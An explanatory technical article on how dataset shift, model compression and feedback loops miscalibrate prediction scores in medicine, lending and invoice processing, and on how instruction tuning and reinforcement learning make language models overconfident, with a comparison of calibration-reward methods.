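Let X be the inputs of a case and Y its outcome, coded 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) classifies shifts in the joint distribution P(X, Y) by which part of it changes.

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X), the mix of inputs | P(Y given X) | A model built on elderly patients serves younger ones |
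| Prior probability shift | P(Y), the base rate | P(X given Y) | A rare disease becomes common in an outbreak |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X) | Sometimes P(X) | New guidelines attach a different diagnosis to the same features |

Covariate shift doesn't affect calibration if a score equals P(Y = 1 | X) for every possible input, because that probability doesn't depend on how often each input appears. Real scores rarely meet that standard, so a change in the mix of inputs can make them miscalibrated. In the invoice example, the 400 entries with a score of 0.6 were half typed, with 75% right, and half handwritten, with 45% right. If handwritten invoices grow to three quarters of the group, its accuracy falls to 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.525. Accuracy on each kind of invoice hasn't changed, but a score of 0.6 is now too high for the group.

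Concept drift makes a score wrong even if it was previously right for every input. Suppose a new tax rule requires the company to post net amounts instead of gross ones. The model still extracts the gross amount with a score of 0.9, but that amount is now wrong. Checks on the inputs would find nothing unusual because the invoices look the same.

The categories overlap, because a prior probability shift also changes how outcomes depend on inputs. When the base rate changes and P(X | Y) does not, P(Y | X) has to change. It changes in a regular way, so the effect on a score is easy to calculate.

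### What a score means after the base rate falls

Let π be the base rate when the model learned, and π′ the base rate now. Bayes' rule in odds form gives, for a case with inputs x:

P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common these inputs are among cases with the event than among cases without it. A prior probability shift leaves it alone and replaces π with π′. Dividing the new equation by the old one cancels the likelihood ratio:

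new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)]

If the base rate falls from 10% to 2%, the odds of the event go from 1/9 to 1/49, so the correction multiplies every case's odds by 9/49, or 0.184. A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, which become 0.184, giving a probability of 0.184 / 1.184, or about 0.155. By the same calculation, a score of 0.9 is corrected to 0.62 and a score of 0.1 to 0.02.

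Multiplying all odds by one number adds a constant to all log-odds, here −1.69. If the scores were calibrated before, the calibration intercept moves from 0 to −1.69 and the slope stays at 1. The order of the cases and the c-statistic do not change, so anyone who monitors only discrimination will miss the shift.

A rising base rate has the opposite effect, making scores too low. Guan and colleagues describe a model that moves from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis to one where 20% do. If nothing else differs, a score of 0.5 at the second hospital corresponds to a 69% probability of sepsis. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* reports a real case, in which a model predicts coronary aneurysms in patients with Kawasaki disease. The aneurysm rate was 2.4% in Suzhou and 9.7% in Fuzhou, a 4.4-fold difference in odds, and the researchers responded by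 refitting only the model's intercept.

The formula holds only if cases with the event look the same as before. If a prevention programme removes mostly mild cases, the remaining ones are more severe on average, so P(X | Y = 1) has changed and no single factor corrects every score.

### Heart surgery, COVID-19 and kidney injury

EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) summarises its record over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%, so predicted deaths rose from 1.4 to 2.7 times the actual number. The c-statistic stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline.

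Patients became older and more of them had had a recent heart attack, which raised their predicted risk. Meanwhile, outcomes improved quickly, as Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) note in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. Better care may explain both changes, since it may have made surgeons more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

The prior-shift formula would have corrected only part of the miscalibration. For a fall in mortality from 4.1% to 2.8%, it multiplies the predicted odds by 0.67. But because mortality fell while the patients became riskier, the odds needed to fall by roughly half just to keep the overstatement from growing.

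A comparable change took place within two years during the COVID-19 pandemic. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, predicted 28-day survival for patients of Northwell Health, a New York hospital group. They trained three types of model on 7,346 patients from 11 hospitals, tested them on 1,889 at a twelfth, and then applied the unchanged models to 25,677 later patients at all 12. Survival was 77.0% in the first two groups combined and 89.1% in the later one.

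The main model's AUC fell from 0.772 to 0.758, while its integrated calibration index, which resembles ECE but uses a smooth curve instead of bins, rose from 0.047 to 0.119. An error of 0.119 is close to the 12-point rise in survival, which is what we would expect if predictions had hardly changed while outcomes improved. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, rose from 0.912 to 0.945. It tends to rise when the predicted outcome becomes more common, so a hospital that tracked only this measure would have concluded that the model was improving.

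The other two models, a logistic regression and a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, ended at 0.116 and 0.109, so the more flexible method helped little. Adjusting only the intercept whenever the error passed a limit brought all three models down to between 0.015 and 0.021. This suggests that the overall level of risk had changed much more than the relative weights of the predictors. The comparison mixes the effects of time and place, because the first test used one hospital and the second used twelve.

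In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues built seven models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each over the next nine years. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, which by itself would lower the correct score for a patient from 0.20 to about 0.165. All seven models kept their discrimination, but all overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees.

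*Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2018) repeated the design for death within 30 days, again with seven methods. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis that covers both outcomes, links the growing overprediction to falling event rates. The methods diverged from one another because of changes in the links between predictors and outcome in the kidney data, and because of changes in the mix of patients in the mortality data. A plausible explanation for the mortality result is that flexible models come closer to P(Y | X) across the whole range of patients, so a new mix affects them less.

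Model type does not reliably predict how much calibration will drift, though. In the mortality data, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, describes a hospital readmission study in which logistic regression stayed better calibrated than tree-based models. On later data, logistic regression kept calibration slopes near 1, while the tree-based models had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93.

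### Better measurements and wider use

Organisations also cause shifts themselves, for example by changing how they measure a predictor. Jenkins and colleagues cite nine real cases in which such a change made a model miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues add that this can happen even when the new measurements are better.

For example, an invoice model might have one input, whether the invoice matches a purchase order, and half of all invoices do. The model correctly posts 95% of matching invoices and 55% of the rest. During training, the software that checks for a match is wrong 20% of the time. The model therefore correctly posts 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 87% of invoices marked as matching and 63% of those marked as not matching. It learns to give these two groups scores of 0.87 and 0.63, which are calibrated.

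Then the company installs software that makes no mistakes. Accuracy in the two groups becomes 95% and 55%, so each score is off by 0.08 and the calibration slope is about 2. Discrimination has improved and the average score still equals the average accuracy of 0.75, so monitoring either measure would not reveal the problem. But if an error costs 9 and a review costs 1, the company still sends matching invoices to the clerk, because their score of 0.87 is below the threshold of 0.889. Releasing them without review would cost an average of only 0.45 each.

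Some models depend on the pipeline more than their builders realise. Van Calster and colleagues describe a deep-learning model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, pain and other personal characteristics, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched on scanner model, manufacturer and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. New scanners could therefore change this model's scores even if a hospital's patients stayed the same.

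Using a model more widely can affect its performance more than years of gradual drift. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) examines stored scores from two live models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, one of which predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. In that model's first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one with the outcome. In February 2021, the hospital began applying the model to a much broader group of patients, and the number jumped to 136. The share of flagged patients with the outcome therefore fell from about 5% to under 1%. Within the original group, staff still had to screen only 22 flagged patients to find one with the outcome.

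Moving a model between hospitals has similarly unpredictable effects on calibration. Van Calster and colleagues report a test of one COVID-19 mortality model on 24 cohorts in 16 countries. Observed deaths were 0.65 times the predicted number overall, but the 95% prediction interval for this ratio in a new cohort ran from 0.23 to 1.89. The model could predict four times as many deaths as occur in one place and about half as many in another.

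### When a supplier replaces or compresses the model

A company that pays to use a model through an API may not know when the supplier has changed it. Guan and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. The study did not measure calibration, and some of the changes may be random, since a language model can answer the same question differently even on the same day. Still, any calibration measured in the first round would be based partly on answers the model no longer gave in the second.

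Customers often cannot correct the model that produces the scores. Davis and colleagues point out that licences can forbid hospitals from recalibrating or retraining a supplier's model, and that hospitals have already had to switch off proprietary tools because of drift.

The same model can also behave differently when somebody makes it cheaper to run. Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, which saves memory and computing cost. *Bits or permutations* (2026) measured the effect on small language models answering multiple-choice questions. These are the results for a model with 0.6 billion parameters:

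| Bits per weight | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 0.670 | 0.487 | 0.183 |
| 6 | 0.679 | 0.512 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.683 | 0.351 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.767 | 0.254 | 0.514 |

Quantizing the model to as few as 6 bits had little effect. At 4 bits, its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points while its confidence stayed the same, and at 3 bits its confidence rose as its accuracy collapsed. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, was less affected at 4 bits, with its expected calibration error (ECE) rising from 0.240 to 0.284. Averaging the answers over four orderings of the options cut the smaller model's ECE at 4 bits to 0.087, but this takes four runs per question, which offsets some of the savings from quantization.

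Other studies report lower confidence after quantisation. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found slightly lower average confidence in most 4-bit models, with drops of 13% and 11% for LLaMA-2-7B on two datasets. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which a 4-bit method lowered models' confidence in the true answer and raised calibration error, especially where the original model was unsure. The 2024 result is compatible with the table, because probability can move from the true answer to a wrong one without lowering confidence in the chosen answer.

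A monitor that alerts only when confidence drops may give no warning that accuracy has fallen. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) examined factual questions that a model answered correctly before compression and wrongly afterwards. Under the strongest compression settings, models lost 85% to 99% of their previously correct answers. Confidence on the lost answers fell almost to zero with two 2-bit methods but stayed around 0.4 with a third. Sharp falls in confidence came only after accuracy had deteriorated.

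*Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (2026) is more favourable to compression. It tested six methods on models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and judged 4 bits the best compromise between reliability and efficiency. But one of its main measures is discrimination, which is how well the spread of a model's answer probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones. A compressed model can discriminate as well as before and still need a new threshold.

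ECE can also mislead here. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) warns that ECE may change because the model has become more biased towards one answer label. It adds that batch size, the number of requests a server processes together, can alter a model's output, and that one 8-bit method introduces a separate dependence on batch size. The same invoice might therefore get a different score at peak load if the server forms larger batches then. All of these tests used benchmark questions, so a company that compresses its model still has to measure the effect on its own cases.

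### Scores that change the outcomes they predict

Hospitals use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment prevents the predicted event. Suppose a score correctly gives each of 100 patients a 0.30 risk without treatment, doctors treat everyone above 0.20, and treatment prevents half of the events. Fifteen patients have the event instead of 30, so the score appears to be twice too high. If an analyst recalibrates it on these outcomes, 0.30 becomes 0.15, which is below the treatment threshold. Doctors then stop treating similar patients, and the number of events goes back up to 30.

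A score that understates untreated risk can also appear accurate when treatment prevents some of the events. If the untreated risk of those patients doubles to 0.60 and treatment still prevents half of the events, 30 of the 100 patients have the event. The score of 0.30 then matches the observed frequency exactly, although it is half the risk the patients would face without treatment. Van Calster and colleagues write that "we never observe what could have happened without intervention". They also note that staff may measure a model's inputs more carefully once it is introduced, which can distort its predictions, as in the invoice example.

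T-MACS, a decision aid in use in Greater Manchester, estimates the probability that a patient with chest pain has an acute coronary syndrome. In an earlier study, it identified 40% of patients as having a risk below 2% and being fit for immediate discharge. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that using the tool changes both the mix of patients and the links between predictors and outcome. The paper is a plan for measuring drift over about 14,000 patient episodes and contains no results, so the argument is still a prediction for T-MACS.

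In other settings, acting on the score prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A lender that rejects an applicant does not learn whether that person would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label (a known outcome).

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with a repayment score of 0.9 and 1,000 with a score of 0.6, and approves only those above 0.8. Of the approved applicants, 90% repay, so the expected calibration error (ECE) on known outcomes is 0. If the economy has improved and 85% of the rejected applicants would have repaid, their score is 0.25 too low and the ECE over all applicants is 0.125. The lender can't detect this error from its records, which contain repayment outcomes only for approved applicants, so it keeps rejecting people who would repay.

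A lender that approves some applicants as exceptions still does not know how many of the others would have repaid. If loan officers approve 100 of the 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.6 and 85 repay, the officers may have picked the safest applicants. Since nothing is known about the other 900, the repayment rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 8.5% to 98.5%.

The direction of the bias depends on which cases have known outcomes. The lender lacks outcomes only for people with low scores, so it can discover that it approved too many applicants but not that it rejected too many. The invoice company is better placed because the clerk's review shows whether an entry was right, but it lacks outcomes for the entries it releases without review unless it audits some of them.

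### Shifts that do no harm

Many shifts leave scores about as good as they were. *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) followed EuroSCORE II, the successor to the heart-surgery model, over 103,404 procedures in the Netherlands from 2013 to 2019. The share of planned operations fell from 75% to 54%, but the model's performance did not change substantially. It overstated mortality throughout, so the shift did not cause its miscalibration. A slow drift could have gone unnoticed, because an average quarter had only 103 deaths, which gives the ratio of observed to expected deaths a standard error of about 10%.

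The base rate can change a lot without causing a large calibration error. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* applied a score from 2015 unchanged to four later surveys. In 2015, 8.56% of respondents had the outcome. The table gives changes from 2015 in percentage points.

| Year | Change in observed rate | Change the score predicted | Observed / expected |
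|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | −1.19 | +0.37 | 0.825 |
| 2019 | +0.34 | +1.10 | 0.921 |
| 2021 | +1.61 | +1.39 | 1.021 |
| 2023 | +0.90 | +1.92 | 0.902 |

The score was best calibrated in 2021, even though the observed rate changed most that year, because changes in respondents' risk factors accounted for nearly all of the rise. In 2019 the observed rate hardly changed, but the score overestimated risk by about 9% because changes in the risk factors led it to predict an increase that mostly did not happen. An alarm based on the observed rate would therefore have gone off in 2021 and missed the miscalibration in 2019.

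Even real changes in how predictors relate to outcomes can partly cancel each other out. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed between periods in a Silesian intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020. On later patients, the fitted model still kept its discrimination and a calibration slope near 1, and only its intercept changed.

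A shift is harmful when it changes how often the event occurs among cases with the same score by enough to change what people should do. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a risk above 10%. After the fall in the base rate from 10% to 2%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a risk of 15.5%, so the score is badly miscalibrated but the patient should still be treated. Patients with scores between 0.10 and 0.377 now have risks below 10% and get unnecessary treatment. The harm depends on how many patients fall in that range, which can't be determined from the size of the shift or the ECE.

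*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the shift showed no effect on clinical usefulness in a decision curve analysis, which weighs correct treatments against unnecessary ones across a range of thresholds. A hospital using a threshold the researchers did not examine could still be affected.

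Sometimes an organisation wants to see how far outcomes have moved from a model's predictions. Vanderbilt's other live model predicts readmission within 30 days, and the hospital uses it to judge the quality of its care. The ratio of observed to predicted readmissions held roughly steady for two and a half years and may have begun to fall in the last year of the study. Davis and colleagues note that this could mean growing miscalibration or better care. Recalibrating the model every year would return the ratio to 1 and remove any sign of improvement.

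## How training makes language models overconfident

The training that turns a language model into a useful assistant can leave its confidence well above its accuracy from its first day in production, before any shift occurs.

Developers have two main ways of getting a confidence score from a language model. They can use the probabilities the model computes for its tokens, or they can ask it to write a number, such as "90%", after its answer. Neither score necessarily equals the chance that the answer is right.

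Token probabilities measure how likely the model is to write a particular text. Suppose the invoice model gives "1500" a probability of 0.5 and "1,500.00" a probability of 0.45. Both are the same amount, so the model gives that amount a probability of 0.95, but whichever version it writes scores at most 0.5. Reasoning can instead make the score too high. When a model works through a problem before answering, the working usually determines the answer, so the answer's tokens can have a probability close to 1 even when the working contains a mistake.

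A language model generates a stated confidence, such as "90%", the same way it generates any other text. Unless training compares that number with whether the model's answers are correct, nothing makes it match how often the model is right. Another method, P(True), shows the model an answer, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of the token "true" as the confidence score.

### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

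In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. On average, this loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies, so overconfidence raises it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) argues that this can also calibrate a model over whole answers grouped by meaning, if the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it writes one. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. It also predicts that step-by-step reasoning can break calibration, because a model usually can't predict its final answer to a hard mathematics problem until it has finished the working.

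Developers then train the model to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that an RLHF model looked very miscalibrated, although temperature scaling largely fixed this on several tasks. OpenAI had reported that RLHF can worsen the calibration of GPT-4's token probabilities, and *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) replicated this finding with Llama-2-70B. It also found that several commercial models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, so asking a model for a confidence score looked like a remedy.

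Newer models show the same loss of calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026) tested six open models on MMLU before and after instruction tuning. They ran the tuned models with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's text from the assistant's. The table gives the ECE of the token probabilities.

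| Model | Pre-trained | Tuned, no template | Tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Mean | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Mean accuracy rose from 68% to 73% over the same steps, even as the models' confidence scores became less reliable. Tuning caused most of that decline, and the template caused only a little.

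Asking for a number did not help in this test: with the chat template, the ECE of stated percentages was between 0.41 and 0.71. The test penalizes stated confidence heavily, because the researchers asked about each of the four options separately and three of them are always wrong. A model that answers "90%" every time scores very badly, whereas the token probabilities of the four options cannot add up to more than 1. But *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) scored a model's own answers to mathematics problems and also found stated confidence worse, with an ECE of 0.435 for Qwen3-8B against 0.311 for token probabilities. The 2023 remedy of asking for a number therefore does not work for every newer model.

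Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed each model the same answer once as the assistant's reply and once in the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher for the assistant's reply, depending on how they asked. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. The effect varied a lot, and for Llama 3.1 (70B) the stated percentage differed by only 1.5 points. A company that asks a model to rate its own reply may get a higher score than if the same text came from someone else.

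### A reward for right answers alone

Developers now train reasoning models largely with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a maths or coding problem, a program checks the answer, and the reward is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time receives an average reward of 0.7 whether it states a confidence of 70% or 100%, so the reward penalises a confident error no more than a tentative one.

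Ma and colleagues go further, claiming that this reward makes overconfidence unavoidable because the best possible model puts all its probability on a single response. Their proof shows only that such a model is among the best, since one that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same reward. Still, confidence did rise when they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The mean probability the model gave its responses went from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

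The choice of training algorithm can add to overconfidence. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no events. The reward was the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, but GRPO produced highly overconfident ones because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation.

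Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 and the model's reports are all close to 0.9. Raising a report by a small amount d increases the reward by about 1.1d if the event happens and reduces it by about 10d if it does not. The event is nine times as likely to happen as not, so these effects cancel on average and the reports stay near 0.9. But if all the reports in a group are scored against the same outcome, their rewards are about nine times as spread out when the event does not happen. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation therefore makes the gains and losses equal in size. Upward updates are still nine times as frequent as downward ones, so the reports climb towards 1.

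However, training on correctness does not always raise ECE. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the ECE of token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. They argue that overconfidence still grew, because a measure restricted to overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. As published, that measure sums only some of the terms in ECE, so it cannot exceed ECE, and the reported 0.362 must come from a different formula.

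Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found the same for stated confidence on mathematics, where RLVR lowered ECE from 0.344 to 0.315. But on general reasoning tasks outside the training data, accuracy fell slightly and ECE rose from 0.469 to 0.515. Confidence seems to stay high across tasks, while accuracy improves mainly on tasks like those in training.

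### Adding confidence to the reward

A developer can make confident errors costly by adding a squared-error term to the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced this method under the name RLCR. The model states a confidence q after its answer and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is p² − (q − p)², which is highest when q = p. At p = 0.7, a model that always reports 1.0 earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.40. One that reports 0.7 earns 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, for an average of 0.49.

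If the model reports its confidence accurately, its average reward is p², where p is the chance that its answer is right. This always grows with p, so the model cannot gain by giving worse answers. A logarithmic penalty also rewards accurate reports, but it can reward worse answers more. If the best available answer has a 30% chance of being right, an accurate report earns −0.31 on average, while an answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 with a stated confidence of 0. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model trained with the logarithmic penalty gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. Its ECE was 0, the best possible score, but its accuracy was also 0. With the squared penalty, accuracy was 34.4% and ECE was 0.02.

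*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the bound on the squared penalty, which can never exceed 1. The penalty's weight also matters. If a developer doubled it, the 30% answer with an accurate report would earn 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, and an answer certain to be wrong would again earn more.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained Llama-3-8B on factual questions with the same reward, written in a different form. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The model stated a confidence above 0.7 for 88.6% of its wrong answers before training and 3.9% afterwards. The published starting ECE is probably too low, because ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which was 0.52 before training. The true improvement may therefore be larger.

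The final figure of 0.049 is a less reliable guide to other data. Across five question sets, the trained model's average ECE was 0.119. The model was underconfident on TriviaQA, where its mean confidence was about 0.48 and its accuracy was 0.68. It was overconfident on 2WikiMultihopQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, with a mean confidence of about 0.44 and an accuracy of 0.28. In another check, the model stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on 57 of 500 questions, and 78% of its sampled answers to those questions were correct. If an error costs nine times as much as a review, as in the invoice example, a company should still have a person review those answers.

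### Whether calibration costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues claim that RLCR's two aims, accuracy and calibration, conflict. Training changes a model step by step along a gradient, the direction that improves its objective fastest. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and calibration point in opposing directions, assuming that the model is overconfident and that its more confident responses are more often right.

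To illustrate the conflict in the proof, suppose a model gives two responses to a question equally often. Response A is right, with confidence 0.95, and response B is wrong, with confidence 0.85. Accuracy is 0.50 and mean confidence is 0.90. If training lowers mean confidence by changing which response the model gives, it has to make B more frequent, which lowers accuracy.

But the proof assumes that accuracy, which confidence should match, stays fixed. If the model gives A 60% of the time instead, accuracy rises to 0.60 and mean confidence only to 0.91, so the gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.31. If it gives A 40% of the time, mean confidence falls to 0.89 but the gap grows to 0.49. In this set-up, a small increase in accuracy never widens the gap, because the right and wrong responses cannot differ in confidence by more than 1. The model can also keep giving both responses and learn to state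 lower confidence after each.

Their own method, DCPO, gives the answer and the stated confidence separate rewards and applies each reward only to its own tokens. The confidence target combines whether the answer was right with how many answers in the group were right. When they removed the separation, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. Even with separate tokens, the two aims are not completely isolated, because both rewards change the same weights.

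Three groups have compared plain reinforcement learning, RLCR and DCPO on Qwen3-8B, trained on the same collection of mathematics problems. The third comparison is in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The table shows accuracy on mathematics, then the ECE of stated confidence. The groups used different test sets, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
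|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, 0.372 | 56.5%, 0.139 | 60.8%, 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, 0.315 | 65.3%, 0.145 | 64.7%, 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, 0.199 | 68.2%, 0.159 | 72.2%, 0.217 |

RLCR lost about one point of accuracy in the first study, gained one in the second and lost two in the third. In the first study, it was also nearly four points less accurate than a GRPO run scored by token probabilities, which reached 60.4%. The largest drop that Ma and colleagues report is from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, a difference of about two problems on a test with only 30.

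These results are consistent with the proof, which concerns the direction of a single training step, not the end of training. But they are evidence against the stronger reading that a calibrated model must be less accurate. The Llama-3-8B experiment adds little on this point. Its accuracy held up, but Guo, Gu and colleagues compared the trained model only with the untrained one, and training on correctness alone might have raised accuracy further.

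DCPO's advantage in calibration is also uncertain. When Fan and colleagues reran the method, its ECE on mathematics was no better than that of training on correctness alone. Each group reports that its own method beats the others, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence than any of these rankings.

### Why stated confidence clusters on a few values

A calibration reward can only reinforce numbers that the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models before calibration training, and fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5. They call the distribution of stated confidence before training the confidence prior, and prove that the training signal for each number is proportional to how often the model produces it.

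Suppose the right confidence for a question is 0.3, but the model says 0.9 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. The average penalty is 0.57 for saying 0.9 and 0.21 for saying 0.3, so the reward favours 0.3. But training pushes the model towards 0.3 only about a twenty-fifth as strongly as it would if the model produced both numbers equally often. The model's initial tendency to say 0.9 therefore persists through much of the training. After RLCR, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of problems, than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

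Wang and colleagues propose a preliminary stage called CalibSFT, which shows the model examples with a wide range of confidence values. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are correct, each correct response gets a target of 0.8 and each wrong one 0.3. They then balance the examples across target values and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in correct responses. Running CalibSFT before RLCR lowered ECE on mathematics from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised accuracy from 65.3% to 67.2%.

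If a model could tell its right responses from its wrong ones perfectly, calibrated scores would be 1 and 0, but the halfway target would still train it to give 0.8 and 0.3. Fan and colleagues, who use a similar target, acknowledge that it pulls confidence towards the question's average and does not guarantee calibration for individual answers.

When confidence scores cluster on a few values, a company can do less with them, even if they are calibrated. Fan and colleagues tested models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO and found between 10 and 22 usable thresholds in their stated confidences. On code, the DCPO model gave half of its answers its highest score, so a company that wanted to release only the safest 30% could not pick them out by score.

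The model's token probabilities still contain part of the lost information. Fan and colleagues replaced the single confidence score a model wrote with the average of all the scores it might have written, weighted by their probabilities. For the GRPO model on mathematics, this raised the AUC from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining, but ECE fell only from 0.199 to 0.192. The method needs access to token probabilities, which some interfaces do not return.

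Their own method, CREDO, replaces the written number with two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low. The score is the share of probability on the high-confidence token. Because this share varies continuously, training can adjust it directly by squared error, without the model first having to try a better number. CREDO offered 372 usable thresholds on mathematics and 932 on code. In one training run, it reached 75.3% accuracy on mathematics with an ECE of 0.094. CREDO requires control over the model's training and access to its output probabilities, so a company that rents a model through an interface cannot add it.

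### Other tasks and long agent runs

Calibration learned on one kind of task only partly carries over to others. Wang and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on eight general reasoning benchmarks, where accuracy was about 44%.

| Training | ECE on mathematics | ECE on general reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 |
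| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.104 | 0.173 |

On the unfamiliar tasks, every calibration method in the table was better than no training, but the remaining errors were large. An ECE of 0.31 is far too high for an automatic release rule, even though the same model looked much better on mathematics.

In the tests by Fan and colleagues, RLCR's calibration transferred better from code to mathematics than from mathematics to code. On mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.170 when trained on code and 0.159 when trained on mathematics. On code, it had an ECE of 0.228 when trained on mathematics and 0.075 when trained on code. DCPO trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.330 on code, slightly worse than the 0.315 of a model trained on mathematics for correctness alone.

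AI agents pose a different problem, because the outcome that matters comes at the end of many steps. If each of 20 steps independently has a 98% chance of being right, the task succeeds only 67% of the time. A confidence of 0.98 would be calibrated for each step but far too high for the task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that earlier calibration rewards, including RLCR, train confidence in a single output, not in an agent's eventual success on a long task.

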